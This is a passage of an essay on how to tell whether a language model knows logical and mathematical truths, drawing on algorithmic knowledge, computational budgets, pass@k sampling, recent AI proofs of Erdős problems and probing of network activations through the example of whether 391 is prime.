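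The two accounts also make different predictions. Suppose that a model accepts, within a single conversation, that A entails B and that B entails C. If the information available to it in that conversation is closed under entailment, it should accept that A entails C just as readily, and adding more steps should make no difference. If the limit is processing, it should make more errors as the number of steps grows. *LogiConBench* provides some evidence. With worked examples, GPT-5 produced perfect lists about 34 per cent of the time on average. This rate rose to about 58 per cent when the problems needed only short chains of reasoning, but stayed at about 34 per cent when the statements themselves were short. This favours the processing account, though not decisively, because the benchmark's answer key is also more likely to be missing a connection when the chain is longer.

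A better test would use arithmetic, where the right answers are not in doubt. We could put the product 17 × 23 = 391 and the definition of "composite" in the prompt and ask whether 391 is prime. If our model now answers correctly, its original mistake was probably a failure to retrieve what it had stored, as in the reversal experiments. If it still says 391 is prime, a retrieval failure can't be the explanation, because the prompt contains everything it needs.

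## Knowledge that depends on how much computation is allowed

Suppose our model answers that 391 is prime when it is limited to one word, but composite when it can write a few lines of working first. An access table would record this difference by giving each situation its own row. A standard of knowledge that takes computation into account could also explain the difference, because the situations differ only in how much the model can compute before it answers.

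### Algorithmic knowledge

The best-known standard of this kind comes from Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*. They wanted a notion of knowledge for agents that have to act on what they know, and such agents have to be able to work out what they know. They divide an agent's state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. When someone asks about a sentence φ, the algorithm runs on φ and the data, and must eventually stop and return "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows φ if and only if

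A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

"No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that the algorithm can't determine whether the agent knows φ.

Two blackjack players can see the same cards but know different things because one has a better algorithm. Similarly, a spy who intercepts an encrypted message may have all the information that determines its content, and so know what it says on the coarse-grained standard, but have no practical way to read it without the key.

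This definition avoids logical omniscience because an algorithm can return "Yes" for "17 times 23 is 391" and "?" for "391 is composite". Halpern and colleagues also require the algorithm to be part of the agent's state, so that it is the one the agent actually uses when asked. Without this requirement, anyone would count as knowing whether 391 is composite, because anyone can run both a program that always says "Yes" and one that always says "No", and one of the two gives the right answer.

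So far the definition describes belief, because an algorithm can return "Yes" for a false sentence. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only when the agent's information entails the sentence, and "No" only when it doesn't. Any information entails every logical truth, so a sound algorithm never returns "No" for one. If the agent's information is consistent, a sound algorithm also never returns "Yes" for a false sentence of arithmetic. A sound algorithm can return "?" for every sentence, in which case the agent knows nothing. If it never returns "?", the agent knows everything its information entails and is logically omniscient again.

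Our model says "Yes" to "391 is prime", so its algorithm is unsound. If we required soundness for every sentence, this one mistake would mean that the model didn't know that 2 + 2 = 4. Halpern and colleagues allow us to require soundness only for a chosen set of sentences, but the set must include falsehoods, because otherwise the program that always says "Yes" would be sound. To test whether a model knows that 391 is composite, we should also include similar falsehoods, such as "389 is composite" and "397 is composite".

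Halpern and Pucella see a drawback in tying knowledge to an algorithm, because "Alice knows that n is prime" then means that she knows it by one particular procedure, and there may be many. For example, one way to discover that 391 is composite is to find its factors. Another is to use Fermat's theorem that if p is a prime other than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^390 by 391 leaves 285, so someone who did this calculation would know that 391 is composite without knowing any of its factors.

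### Algorithms that use chance

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same question can get "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the theory to algorithms that make random choices. One of its examples is Michael Rabin's test for primes, which picks a random number a below n and does a short calculation with it. The test always returns "prime" if n is prime, but if n is composite, it wrongly returns "prime" for at most half the possible choices of a. For the composite number 391, only 2 of the 390 choices (1 and 390) give the wrong answer.

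The test isn't sound, since it can call a composite number prime, but its answers are still informative. Halpern and Pucella treat a "Yes" as evidence, and measure how strongly it supports the claim that n is prime by

P(Yes | prime) / [P(Yes | prime) + P(Yes | composite)].

The first probability is 1 and the other is at most 1/2, so the weight is at least 2/3. The probability that n is prime differs from this weight because it also depends on how likely n was to be prime before the test. Suppose we run the test ten times on each number, so a composite has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing every time. If only one in 10,000 of the numbers we test is prime, nearly ten composites could pass for every prime that does.

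Repeating Rabin's test helps because, for any composite number, each new choice of a gives another chance of exposing it as composite. We have no such guarantee for a language model. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether 391 is prime, asking a thousand times will only make it clearer that the model usually gives the wrong answer.

### Why there has to be a budget

Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm to stop but don't limit how long it runs, so their definition counts too much as knowledge. For example, a program can go through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. Checking a proof is routine, and every theorem of the system has a proof on the list, so the program eventually reaches them all.

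This program would run forever if we asked it about a sentence with no proof. We can fix that by having it stop after checking all the strings of some length n and return "?". If the axioms are true, the program is now a sound algorithm that always stops, and for any theorem we can choose an n large enough for the program to "know" it. For example, a program only a few pages long would "know" Fermat's Last Theorem.

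Aaronson objects to allowing an unlimited number of steps. If n is 1,000, there are 2^1000 strings of zeros and ones to check, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can finish. The natural remedy is to require a "Yes" within a limited number of steps, as Soysal does with her limit R.

How much a limit on computation rules out depends on how hard it is to find proofs. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether a machine could find a proof of length n in a number of steps proportional to n or n², without searching every string. If so, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. A version of his question is now the P versus NP problem, which asks whether we can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions we can efficiently check. Nearly all computer scientists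 assume the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

### Aaronson's case for feasible computation

Computer scientists generally call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson suggests that our ordinary idea of what we know already relies on this distinction between polynomial-time and slower algorithms.

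The largest known prime of 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1, and the next prime after it was not known. Our ability to print the first prime's digits doesn't explain the difference. If someone proved that 2^k − 1 was prime for some enormous k, most mathematicians would call it a known prime even if the Earth couldn't hold all its digits. The existence of a program that could find the prime doesn't explain the difference either, because a program could also find the next one. There is always a prime between N and 2N, so the search is bound to succeed.

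Aaronson's answer is that we have an algorithm that takes k and produces the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but no comparably efficient algorithm that provably finds the next prime. According to Cramér's conjecture, the gap between neighbouring n-digit primes is never more than about n². Aaronson points out that if someone proved this, "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" would become a known prime by his criterion, even if nobody had calculated any of its digits.

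The same idea helps with Stalnaker's puzzle about 1591. Aaronson proposes that when we ask whether people know an answer, we are asking whether they know how to answer a family of questions. People know a fast way to check products but not a fast way to factor, so they can recognise that 43 × 37 = 1591 but may be unable to give the factors of 1591.

Closure is also less of a problem for know-how. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham listed rules for efficient computation, including the rule that if you can efficiently compute f and g, you can efficiently compute f(g(x)). Applying these rules any number of times gives exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. So a system could know how to do everything that follows by Cobham's rules from what it already knows how to do, and still be unable to factor large numbers, if factoring is as hard as most experts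 think.

### Objections to a polynomial cut-off

Polynomial time is only a rough guide to what anyone can compute in practice. By this standard, an algorithm that takes n^10,000 steps is more efficient than one that takes 1.00000001^n steps, even though for a 100-digit input the first would need 10^20,000 steps and the second about one. Aaronson replies that algorithms like these rarely come up.

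A more serious difficulty is that a single question has no rate of growth. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes about 10^60 steps. Because that number is fixed, it counts as polynomial, so the standard can't explain why someone who knows the rules doesn't know how to play perfectly. It can explain this only for boards of increasing size. Aaronson says we can usually rely on growth rates unless the fixed numbers are ridiculous, as they are here. The same problem arises for "391 is composite", or any other single truth we might ask a model about.

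We also have to choose the family of questions, since one question can belong to several. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family about whether large numbers are composite, which people find hard, and to the family about whether large numbers ending in 0 are composite, which they find easy. Aaronson suggests that knowing the answer depends on having a fast method for some family and recognising that the question belongs to it. Our model might be good at factoring numbers that are a difference of two squares, but that won't help with 391 unless it identifies 391 as 400 − 9.

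Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience. He thinks complexity theory gives a satisfying answer only in the limiting case where questions grow without bound. For one model and one question, stating an actual budget, such as 200 tokens or a dollar's worth of computing, is more useful. We could then say that our model knows 391 is composite when it is allowed 200 tokens but not when it is allowed one.

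### What can be computed from a model's probabilities

A recent definition for language models shows what happens without a budget. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, start from the fact that a model gives a probability to every possible text, which we find by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another. They define two kinds of knowledge:

- A model's explicit knowledge covers the questions it answers correctly with reasonably high probability when we sample from it.
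- Its implicit knowledge covers every question whose answer an algorithm could compute from its probabilities.

Hongler and Emil argue that a model's implicit knowledge goes far beyond its explicit knowledge. For example, a model might play chess badly but still be able to tell whether a move is legal. Since an algorithm could use its judgments of legality to search through every possible game, Hongler and Emil count perfect play as part of the model's implicit knowledge.

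Taken literally, under this definition every model implicitly knows every decidable mathematical truth, meaning every truth of a kind that some algorithm can always settle. For example, an algorithm can determine whether any given whole number is composite. An algorithm with access to a model's probabilities can ignore them and do the same calculation. So by this definition, every model implicitly knows that 391 is composite, even one that gives every token the same probability and therefore writes gibberish.

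The result is worse if we consider questions one at a time. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but either the program that always says "Yes" or the program that always says "No" gives the right answer, so every model implicitly knows the answer too. Halpern and colleagues therefore required an agent to have the algorithm it uses.

Hongler and Emil call their definition informal. They intend it to cover everything that can be inferred from what the model already knows, and they admit that this set of questions is absurdly large, so they concentrate on useful tasks, which they turn into games scored by the model's own probabilities. This lets us identify which implicit knowledge is worth bringing out, but we still need a way to tell whether the knowledge came from the model.

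Aaronson's discussion of waterfalls suggests a test for whether a language model deserves credit for an answer. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as playing chess, because we can label its physical states in a way that matches a chess program's. Aaronson answers that to get a good move from a waterfall, we would need a procedure for translating chess positions into states of the water and those states back into moves. This procedure would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself, and would work just as well without the waterfall. Similarly, we can ask whether the procedure we use to get an answer from a language model would do as well without the model. If that procedure includes a program that factors numbers itself, it would, so the model gets no credit for the factors it finds.

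Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, describe a procedure that passes the test. For a statement s, it calculates

log P(s | "The following statement is true:") − log P(s | "The following statement is false:")

and classifies s as true if the result is positive. The procedure does no arithmetic of its own beyond a subtraction, so if it sorts composite numbers from primes, the model must be doing the work. It could even reveal that our model favours "391 is composite" although it answers "yes" when asked whether 391 is prime.

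Explicit knowledge avoids the absurd results because the answer has to come from sampling the model. The model that writes gibberish has no explicit knowledge of arithmetic. But the 2025 definition doesn't limit how much text a model may write before it answers, and Hongler and Emil say we could regard the output of a chain of thought as either explicit or implicit. If we regard it as explicit, a model that could reliably carry out long division in writing would explicitly know whether any number is prime, however many pages of working it needed.

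The 2026 paper adds "a fixed computation budget" to both definitions. This solves the problem for explicit knowledge but helps less with implicit knowledge. A laptop can factor a 20-digit number in a moment, so even with a small budget, every model gets credit for the same factorisations, including the model that writes gibberish. The budget limits the amount of implicit knowledge, but we still need to check what the model contributed.

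### Many attempts

Researchers often spend a larger budget by sampling many answers to the same question. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer has probability p of being correct, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one answer is correct | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
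| 0.25 (a blind guess among four options) | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A score of 94 per cent at k = 10 can therefore come from guessing alone. A score of 63 per cent at k = 1,000 would be impressive if each answer were a long proof, since nobody writes a valid proof one time in a thousand by hitting keys at random. It wouldn't be impressive on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because picking numbers at random would give the same score.

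How much guessing helps a model depends on the size of the space it is guessing in. In their 2005 paper, Halpern and Pucella analyse a spy who guesses encryption keys at random, and prove that guessing hardly helps when the spy can try only a small fraction of the possible keys. But with a large enough k, guessing works even in the space of proofs. If the sampling procedure gives every token some chance of appearing, then every proof has some chance too. As k grows, pass@k therefore approaches 100 per cent for every theorem, and the model works like a slow version of the program that lists all proofs.

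A high pass@k also doesn't mean the model can identify which of its answers is right. Suppose it correctly answers "No" to "Is 391 prime?" with probability 0.3. If we ask 11 times, the chance of at least one correct answer is 98 per cent, but the chance that most are correct is only 8 per cent. Hongler and Emil's explicit knowledge requires a majority of correct answers, so the model doesn't have it. If we add a program that checks each answer, the combined system can reliably pick out the right one, but this ability comes partly from the checker.

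Averages over many problems can be misleading as well. In an older test by the research organisation Epoch AI, which it describes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard problems twice. It solved six each time and eight in total, so it solved four of them both times. If it had had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, we would expect less than one problem to be solved twice. More probably it had a good chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest. (The two runs used different software, so they weren't exact repeats.)

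### Does training add knowledge or make it easier to reach?

Pass@k became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one or a few attempts at each, but the original "base" models overtook them when allowed many attempts, often a hundred or more.

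Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1 to 54 per cent, but with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten and the trained model only six.

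Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly makes a model more likely to use lines of reasoning that it could already produce. By any ordinary standard for people, a base model that gives a correct answer once in a hundred attempts (p = 0.01) doesn't know the answer, although one might say that it does if it can already produce the reasoning.

A correct answer may be a lucky guess, especially on the AIME. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems and found that most of those problems had at least one valid solution among the samples. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k should count an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. When they used another language model to check the reasoning on AIME problems, the trained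 model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. This result depends on how well the checker can judge a proof.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model could solve some tasks that the base model never solved. Those failures don't prove that the base model had zero chance of success, but a chance too small to show up in any realistic number of samples is not much of an ability. Together, these results suggest that Yue and colleagues were right about many of the training runs of the time, but reinforcement learning can also add abilities that a model didn't have in any useful sense.

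### Did the model know it beforehand?

If a model writes out a correct proof of a theorem in a chain of thought, did it know the theorem before it started? In his 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a standing belief, such as your belief that Paris is the capital of France, from a readiness to form a belief you don't yet have. For example, you may never have had a belief about whether 83,190 is composite, but be ready to form one when someone asks.

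If our model works out in writing that 391 is composite, the text alone doesn't prove that it formed the belief while writing, though it appears to have. It might be reciting a proof that it learned in training, much as some people can remember a line of a song only by singing it from the beginning. To tell the difference, we could check whether the model already gives the right answer without any working, whether it makes false starts that depend on the particular problem, and whether it adapts the proof when we change the numbers.

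If a model was only ready to form the belief that a theorem is true, whether we should say it knew the theorem seems to depend on how much work forming the belief would take. Andrew Wiles started working seriously on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986 and had a complete proof in 1994. In a sense he was ready in 1986 to form the belief that it was true, given eight years, but nobody would say that he knew it then. We do readily say that someone knows that 83,190 is composite before the question comes up. Audi's distinction therefore doesn't remove the need for a computation budget, but it does explain why "the model knew it already" becomes less plausible as the budget grows, even if the model's weights never change.

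### Open problems in 2026

Problems that nobody has solved are a good test, because the model can't have memorised a published proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 such problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture within a fixed budget. It has to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A system therefore can't succeed by guessing, even though each question has only two possible answers.

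Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3 per cent. Epoch AI (2026) adds that each system gets one attempt and 72 hours of working time, and it lists solutions from its other attempts separately. By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Astra's score measures what it could prove in one attempt on that budget, not what it could prove with ten attempts or $3,000.

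None of the systems Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cut-off later than June 2026, which was before anyone solved any of these problems. So when Astra proved its two conjectures, it probably wasn't recalling someone else's solution. It was able to work the proofs out, and it did so when Epoch AI gave it the problem and $300. Until then, on Audi's distinction, it was ready to form these beliefs but didn't have them.

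A month before, OpenAI had published ten results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each one solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. The programmer Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. We can't calculate a success rate without that number.

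*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes a claim that two earlier models have since proved one of Astra's results in an ordinary chat. The result is that nonsofic groups exist, meaning that some of the algebraic structures called groups can't be approximated in a certain way by rearrangements of finite sets. If the claim is right, those models may have been able to prove the result for some time before anyone asked them. But after August, the person asking knew that the problem had been solved and what the answer was, and telling the models either fact would make the task easier. A fair test would ask a model without internet access whether nonsofic groups exist, and would mix that question with others that are still open.

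All ten results came with Lean proofs. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, Lean either accepts a proof or doesn't, so we don't have to trust the model. In Halpern and colleagues' terms, a system that outputs "Yes" only when Lean accepts its proof has a sound algorithm, provided that Lean itself works correctly. But none of the ten had been through peer review, and a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Mistakes are easy to make when writing the formal statement. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and a statement that doesn't account for this could be much easier to prove than the real conjecture.

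SiliconANGLE also reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Bloom's website listed the problems as open only because he hadn't known about those solutions. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it isn't evidence that a system can work one out itself.

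Suppose a company published many new results written by a model, and only some came with Lean proofs. For those, mathematicians would mainly need to check that the formal statements correctly expressed the results. For the rest, they would also have to check the arguments. Until they did, we couldn't say that the model knew those results, however much computation we allowed it, because we wouldn't yet know that they were true.

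## Finding logical knowledge in a network's internal states

So far we have mostly judged our hypothetical model by what it writes. But its activations might contain the right answer even when it writes the wrong one. Suppose prime numbers produce one pattern of activations and composite numbers another, and 391 produces the composite pattern. We could then argue that the model had worked out that 391 is composite, even though it then answered "yes" when asked whether 391 is prime.

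Researchers look for such patterns with probes. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that learns to predict a property from the model's activations. To look for primality, we could run the model on a few thousand numbers, record the activations for each one, and train the probe on most of them using the correct labels. If the probe then classifies the remaining numbers correctly, the activations carry information about which numbers are prime. Whether this shows that the model knows anything depends on what we mean by "information".

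### Shannon information

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon defined information as a reduction in uncertainty. Pick a whole number X at random, and let Y be whether X is prime. Before we learn which number we picked, our uncertainty about Y is its entropy, H(Y), which we measure in bits. (A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.) After we learn X, some uncertainty H(Y|X) may remain. The information that X gives about Y is the difference:

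I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

We have to pick the number at random because "391 is composite" is true in every possible case, so it has probability 1 and no uncertainty. But once we learn which number we picked, the uncertainty disappears again, because the number determines whether it is prime, however hard that would be to work out. So H(Y|X) = 0.

The same is true of any encoding from which someone could in principle recover the number. Examples include the numeral "391", its name in French, and the activations in the network's first layer, before the network has done any arithmetic. Even the activations of a network with random, untrained weights would qualify, as long as different numbers produced different activations. Shannon's measure expresses the coarse-grained standard in bits, and by that measure all these encodings contain complete information about whether the number is prime.

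Computing doesn't help either. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, for any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Anything calculated from X alone can't contain more information about Y than X does. A network calculates its activations from the prompt, so no layer can have more Shannon information about primality than the prompt has. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this to probes for grammar and shows that BERT's vectors for the words of a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, on the mild assumption that BERT never gives the same vector to two different inputs. We therefore need a measure other than Shannon information to find out what a network has worked out.

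### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure of information that accounts for the observer's computational abilities. One of their examples resembles the spy in the previous section, who intercepts a message but can't decrypt it. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted message contains a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but by the new measure it contains almost none for the spy.

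The definition starts with a "predictive family" V, the set of prediction rules that the observer may use. Each rule f looks at x and gives a probability to each possible answer. We score the rule by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average score that rules in V can achieve:

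H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over rules f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average score for rules that see nothing. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues also require that the observer be able to ignore X, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V includes every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon information.

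Take the whole numbers from 2 to 100. There are 99 of them, and 25 are prime, so before we see the number our uncertainty about whether it is prime is

−(25/99) log₂(25/99) − (74/99) log₂(74/99) ≈ 0.815 bits.

Now suppose the observer can see only the last digit. Forty of the numbers end in 0, 4, 6 or 8, and none of these is prime. Twenty end in 2 or 5, and only 2 and 5 are prime. The other 39 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and 23 of them are prime, so the observer is still very unsure whether any one of these is prime. The table compares this observer with others.

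| What the rule can use | Uncertainty left (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.815 | 0 |
| Whether the number is even or odd | 0.566 | 0.249 |
| The last digit | 0.473 | 0.342 |
| The whole number, with no limit on the rule | 0 | 0.815 |

Computation can increase usable information, but not Shannon information. Suppose we rewrite each number from 2 to 100 as its remainders on division by 2, 3, 5 and 7, so that 91 becomes (1, 1, 1, 0) and 97 becomes (1, 1, 2, 6). No two of these numbers have the same four remainders, so the Shannon information stays the same. But every composite number up to 100 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so its list contains a zero. A rule that only checks for a zero extracts about 0.59 bits from the remainders. It misses the rest because the lists for the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 also contain zeros. The same rule extracts only about 0.05 bits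 from ordinary numerals, where a zero only shows that the number is a multiple of 10.

A network might do something similar. A simple rule could extract little from the number's form in the network's early layers, but a lot from its form in the later layers. Xu and colleagues see this as the point of training a network to find useful features.

Their measure is also asymmetric. If factoring is as hard as most experts think, then for an observer with limited computing power, two large primes give plenty of usable information about their product, while the product gives very little about the primes. Our model shows a similar asymmetry, since it can multiply 17 by 23 to get 391 but can't factor 391.

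### Choosing a probe means choosing a standard

A probe is a predictive family, so when we choose a probe, we partly choose a standard of knowledge. If we allow every possible rule, any network that represents each number differently has complete information about which numbers are prime, as on the coarse-grained standard. If we allow only rules that run in polynomial time, we get something close to Aaronson's feasible computation. Most researchers use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. This is a demanding standard, because the network must already have done nearly all the computation. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, activations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information about it but little that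 a linear probe can use.

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) examines whether activations during a chain of thought reveal truth before the answer appears. A deliberately weak probe exceeded 69 per cent accuracy in several parts of the network when it read activations from complete sentences instead of single tokens. The paper then argues that one linear probe for all reasoning is too restrictive, so it sorts the activations into clusters and uses a separate probe for each. Someone who allows only one probe will therefore attribute less knowledge to the model than someone who allows several, even though the activations are the same.

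One principled choice would be to limit the probe to rules that resemble what the rest of the network can do with the activations. This fits Kirsh's account of explicit representation, on which information is explicit for a system only if that system can use it quickly. But later layers are not linear, so a linear probe may miss information that they can use. A large probe may also find information that is unusable to them.

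### When the probe does the work

A probe powerful enough to do trial division can identify primes perfectly from the activations in the first layer, but this would show that the probe can do arithmetic, not that the model knows which numbers are prime.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised this worry about grammar in 2019. If a probe learns to identify nouns and verbs from a network's activations, the activations may encode grammar, or the probe may just have learned the task. They proposed a comparison with a "control task", in which each word has a label chosen at random, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose that a large probe scores 97 per cent on grammar and 92 per cent on random labels, while a small one scores 95 and 65. The small probe is slightly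 less accurate, but its selectivity is 30 points rather than 5, so its result is better evidence about the network.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects this reasoning. It argues that, in terms of Shannon information, learning the task and probing for the structure are the same thing, so researchers should always use the best probe they can find. That is the right advice for estimating Shannon information, but we already know how much of it the activations contain about whether a number is prime, because the number itself determines the answer. Researchers who restrict their probes want to know how much of the work toward that answer the network has already done.

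Control tasks are also less useful for arithmetic than for grammar, because they can expose a probe that memorises answers but not one that computes them. Suppose we label numbers "red" or "blue" by tossing a coin and test the probe on numbers it hasn't seen. A probe that does trial division will identify primes perfectly but do no better than chance on the colours. Its selectivity will be as high as possible, even though it did all the arithmetic itself.

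A better comparison is to train the same kind of probe on the digits of the numbers, or on the activations of an untrained network. If the probe can extract 0.3 bits about primality from the digits but 0.7 bits from a middle layer, the network's processing has made primality easier for the probe to extract. This is the test we took from Aaronson's discussion of waterfalls, where we asked whether the procedure would do as well without the model.

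We also need enough numbers. With only the 99 numbers from 2 to 100, a rule that lists the answers would seem to extract all 0.815 bits, but it would be useless for 101. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the likely error in a measurement of usable information. This limit typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. It is larger for more complex families of rules, so a powerful probe needs more data before we can trust its score.

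### Information and use

If a weak probe can read primality off the activations, the network encodes primality, but it may not use that information to produce its behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes this point about probing in general.

Chalmers relates this to two traditional ways of explaining what a mental state represents. The first says that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a neuron that fires when a vertical edge is in view represents vertical edges. The second says that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. If amplifying some activity makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the activity represents cats. Chalmers reports that the information-based explanation works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. The use-based explanation works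 better for abstract concepts but often leaves it indeterminate what a state represents. Philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

The information a state carries is especially weak grounds for attributing belief in a single logical truth. As we saw with Stalnaker's account of indication, 391 is composite whatever state the network is in, so every state carries that information. A probe avoids this problem because it is tested on many numbers. It tests whether the activations differ between primes and composites, and they might not have. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds the useful requirement that a state must be able to misrepresent. The composite pattern would misrepresent 389, which is prime, if it appeared when the network was given that number. If no possible input could make a state wrong, we have no reason to think that it represents 391 as composite.

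To test whether a network uses the information that probes find in its activations, researchers change the activations and check whether the network's output changes accordingly. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. The researchers could use probes to read from its activations which squares had black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on square e4 would register as white, the network made moves that fit a board with a white piece there.

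Another method starts by finding the internal states that affect a model's output. Kevin Meng and colleagues located the activations that most influenced GPT-J to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in ..." with "Paris", then edited the model so that it said "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edit carried over to some consequences of the new claim. But when given "Rome has a tower called ...", the model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed its answers to only one kind of question, much as in Elga and Rayo's access tables.

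For 391, we could shift the activations from the prime pattern towards the composite one. If the model then answers that 391 is not prime, leaves it off a list of primes and looks for its factors, the pattern has the effects we would expect from a belief that 391 is composite. If the only change is from "yes" to "no", we may just have found the activations that determine which of those two words the model produces.

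### A log with no end

Chalmers sets interpretability researchers the goal of "thought logging", or building a system that lists another system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A simple log of a chess program might have one line for the goal of winning the game and the next for a judgment, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move would win.

He notices that such a log might never end. If a system believes p, it arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A model that believes that 17 times 23 is 391 would then also believe that either 17 times 23 is 391 or the moon is made of cheese. Even this very weak form of closure makes a complete log impossible.

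On the coarse-grained standard, all logical truths would share one entry, but that entry would be useless for finding out what arithmetic the system could do.

Chalmers suggests three ways to keep the log finite. We could record only active judgments, record only the most significant attitudes, or search for attitudes that meet some criterion. The first fits our example best. The model's log would include the product when someone asks for it, and "391 is composite" only if the model worked that out. But this log would omit standing beliefs. A search can cover those if we limit how much computation it uses. Otherwise the search might derive "391 is composite" from the product, and we would then credit the model with having believed it.

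### Four criteria and how much logic they require

Herrmann and Levinstein are philosophers who have tried to say when an internal state deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
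- *Coherence*: the beliefs we read off are roughly consistent with one another, stay the same when we rephrase a sentence, and extend to sentences built with words like "and" and "not".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy doesn't require the model to be right about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein compare interpreting a model to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would start by assuming the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not about quantum computing. For arithmetic, we could start with sums like 3 + 4 and leave out questions about whether thousand-digit numbers are prime.

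High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because other properties can correlate with truth in the test data. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth very accurately, but the sentences they used included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. It stayed low even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

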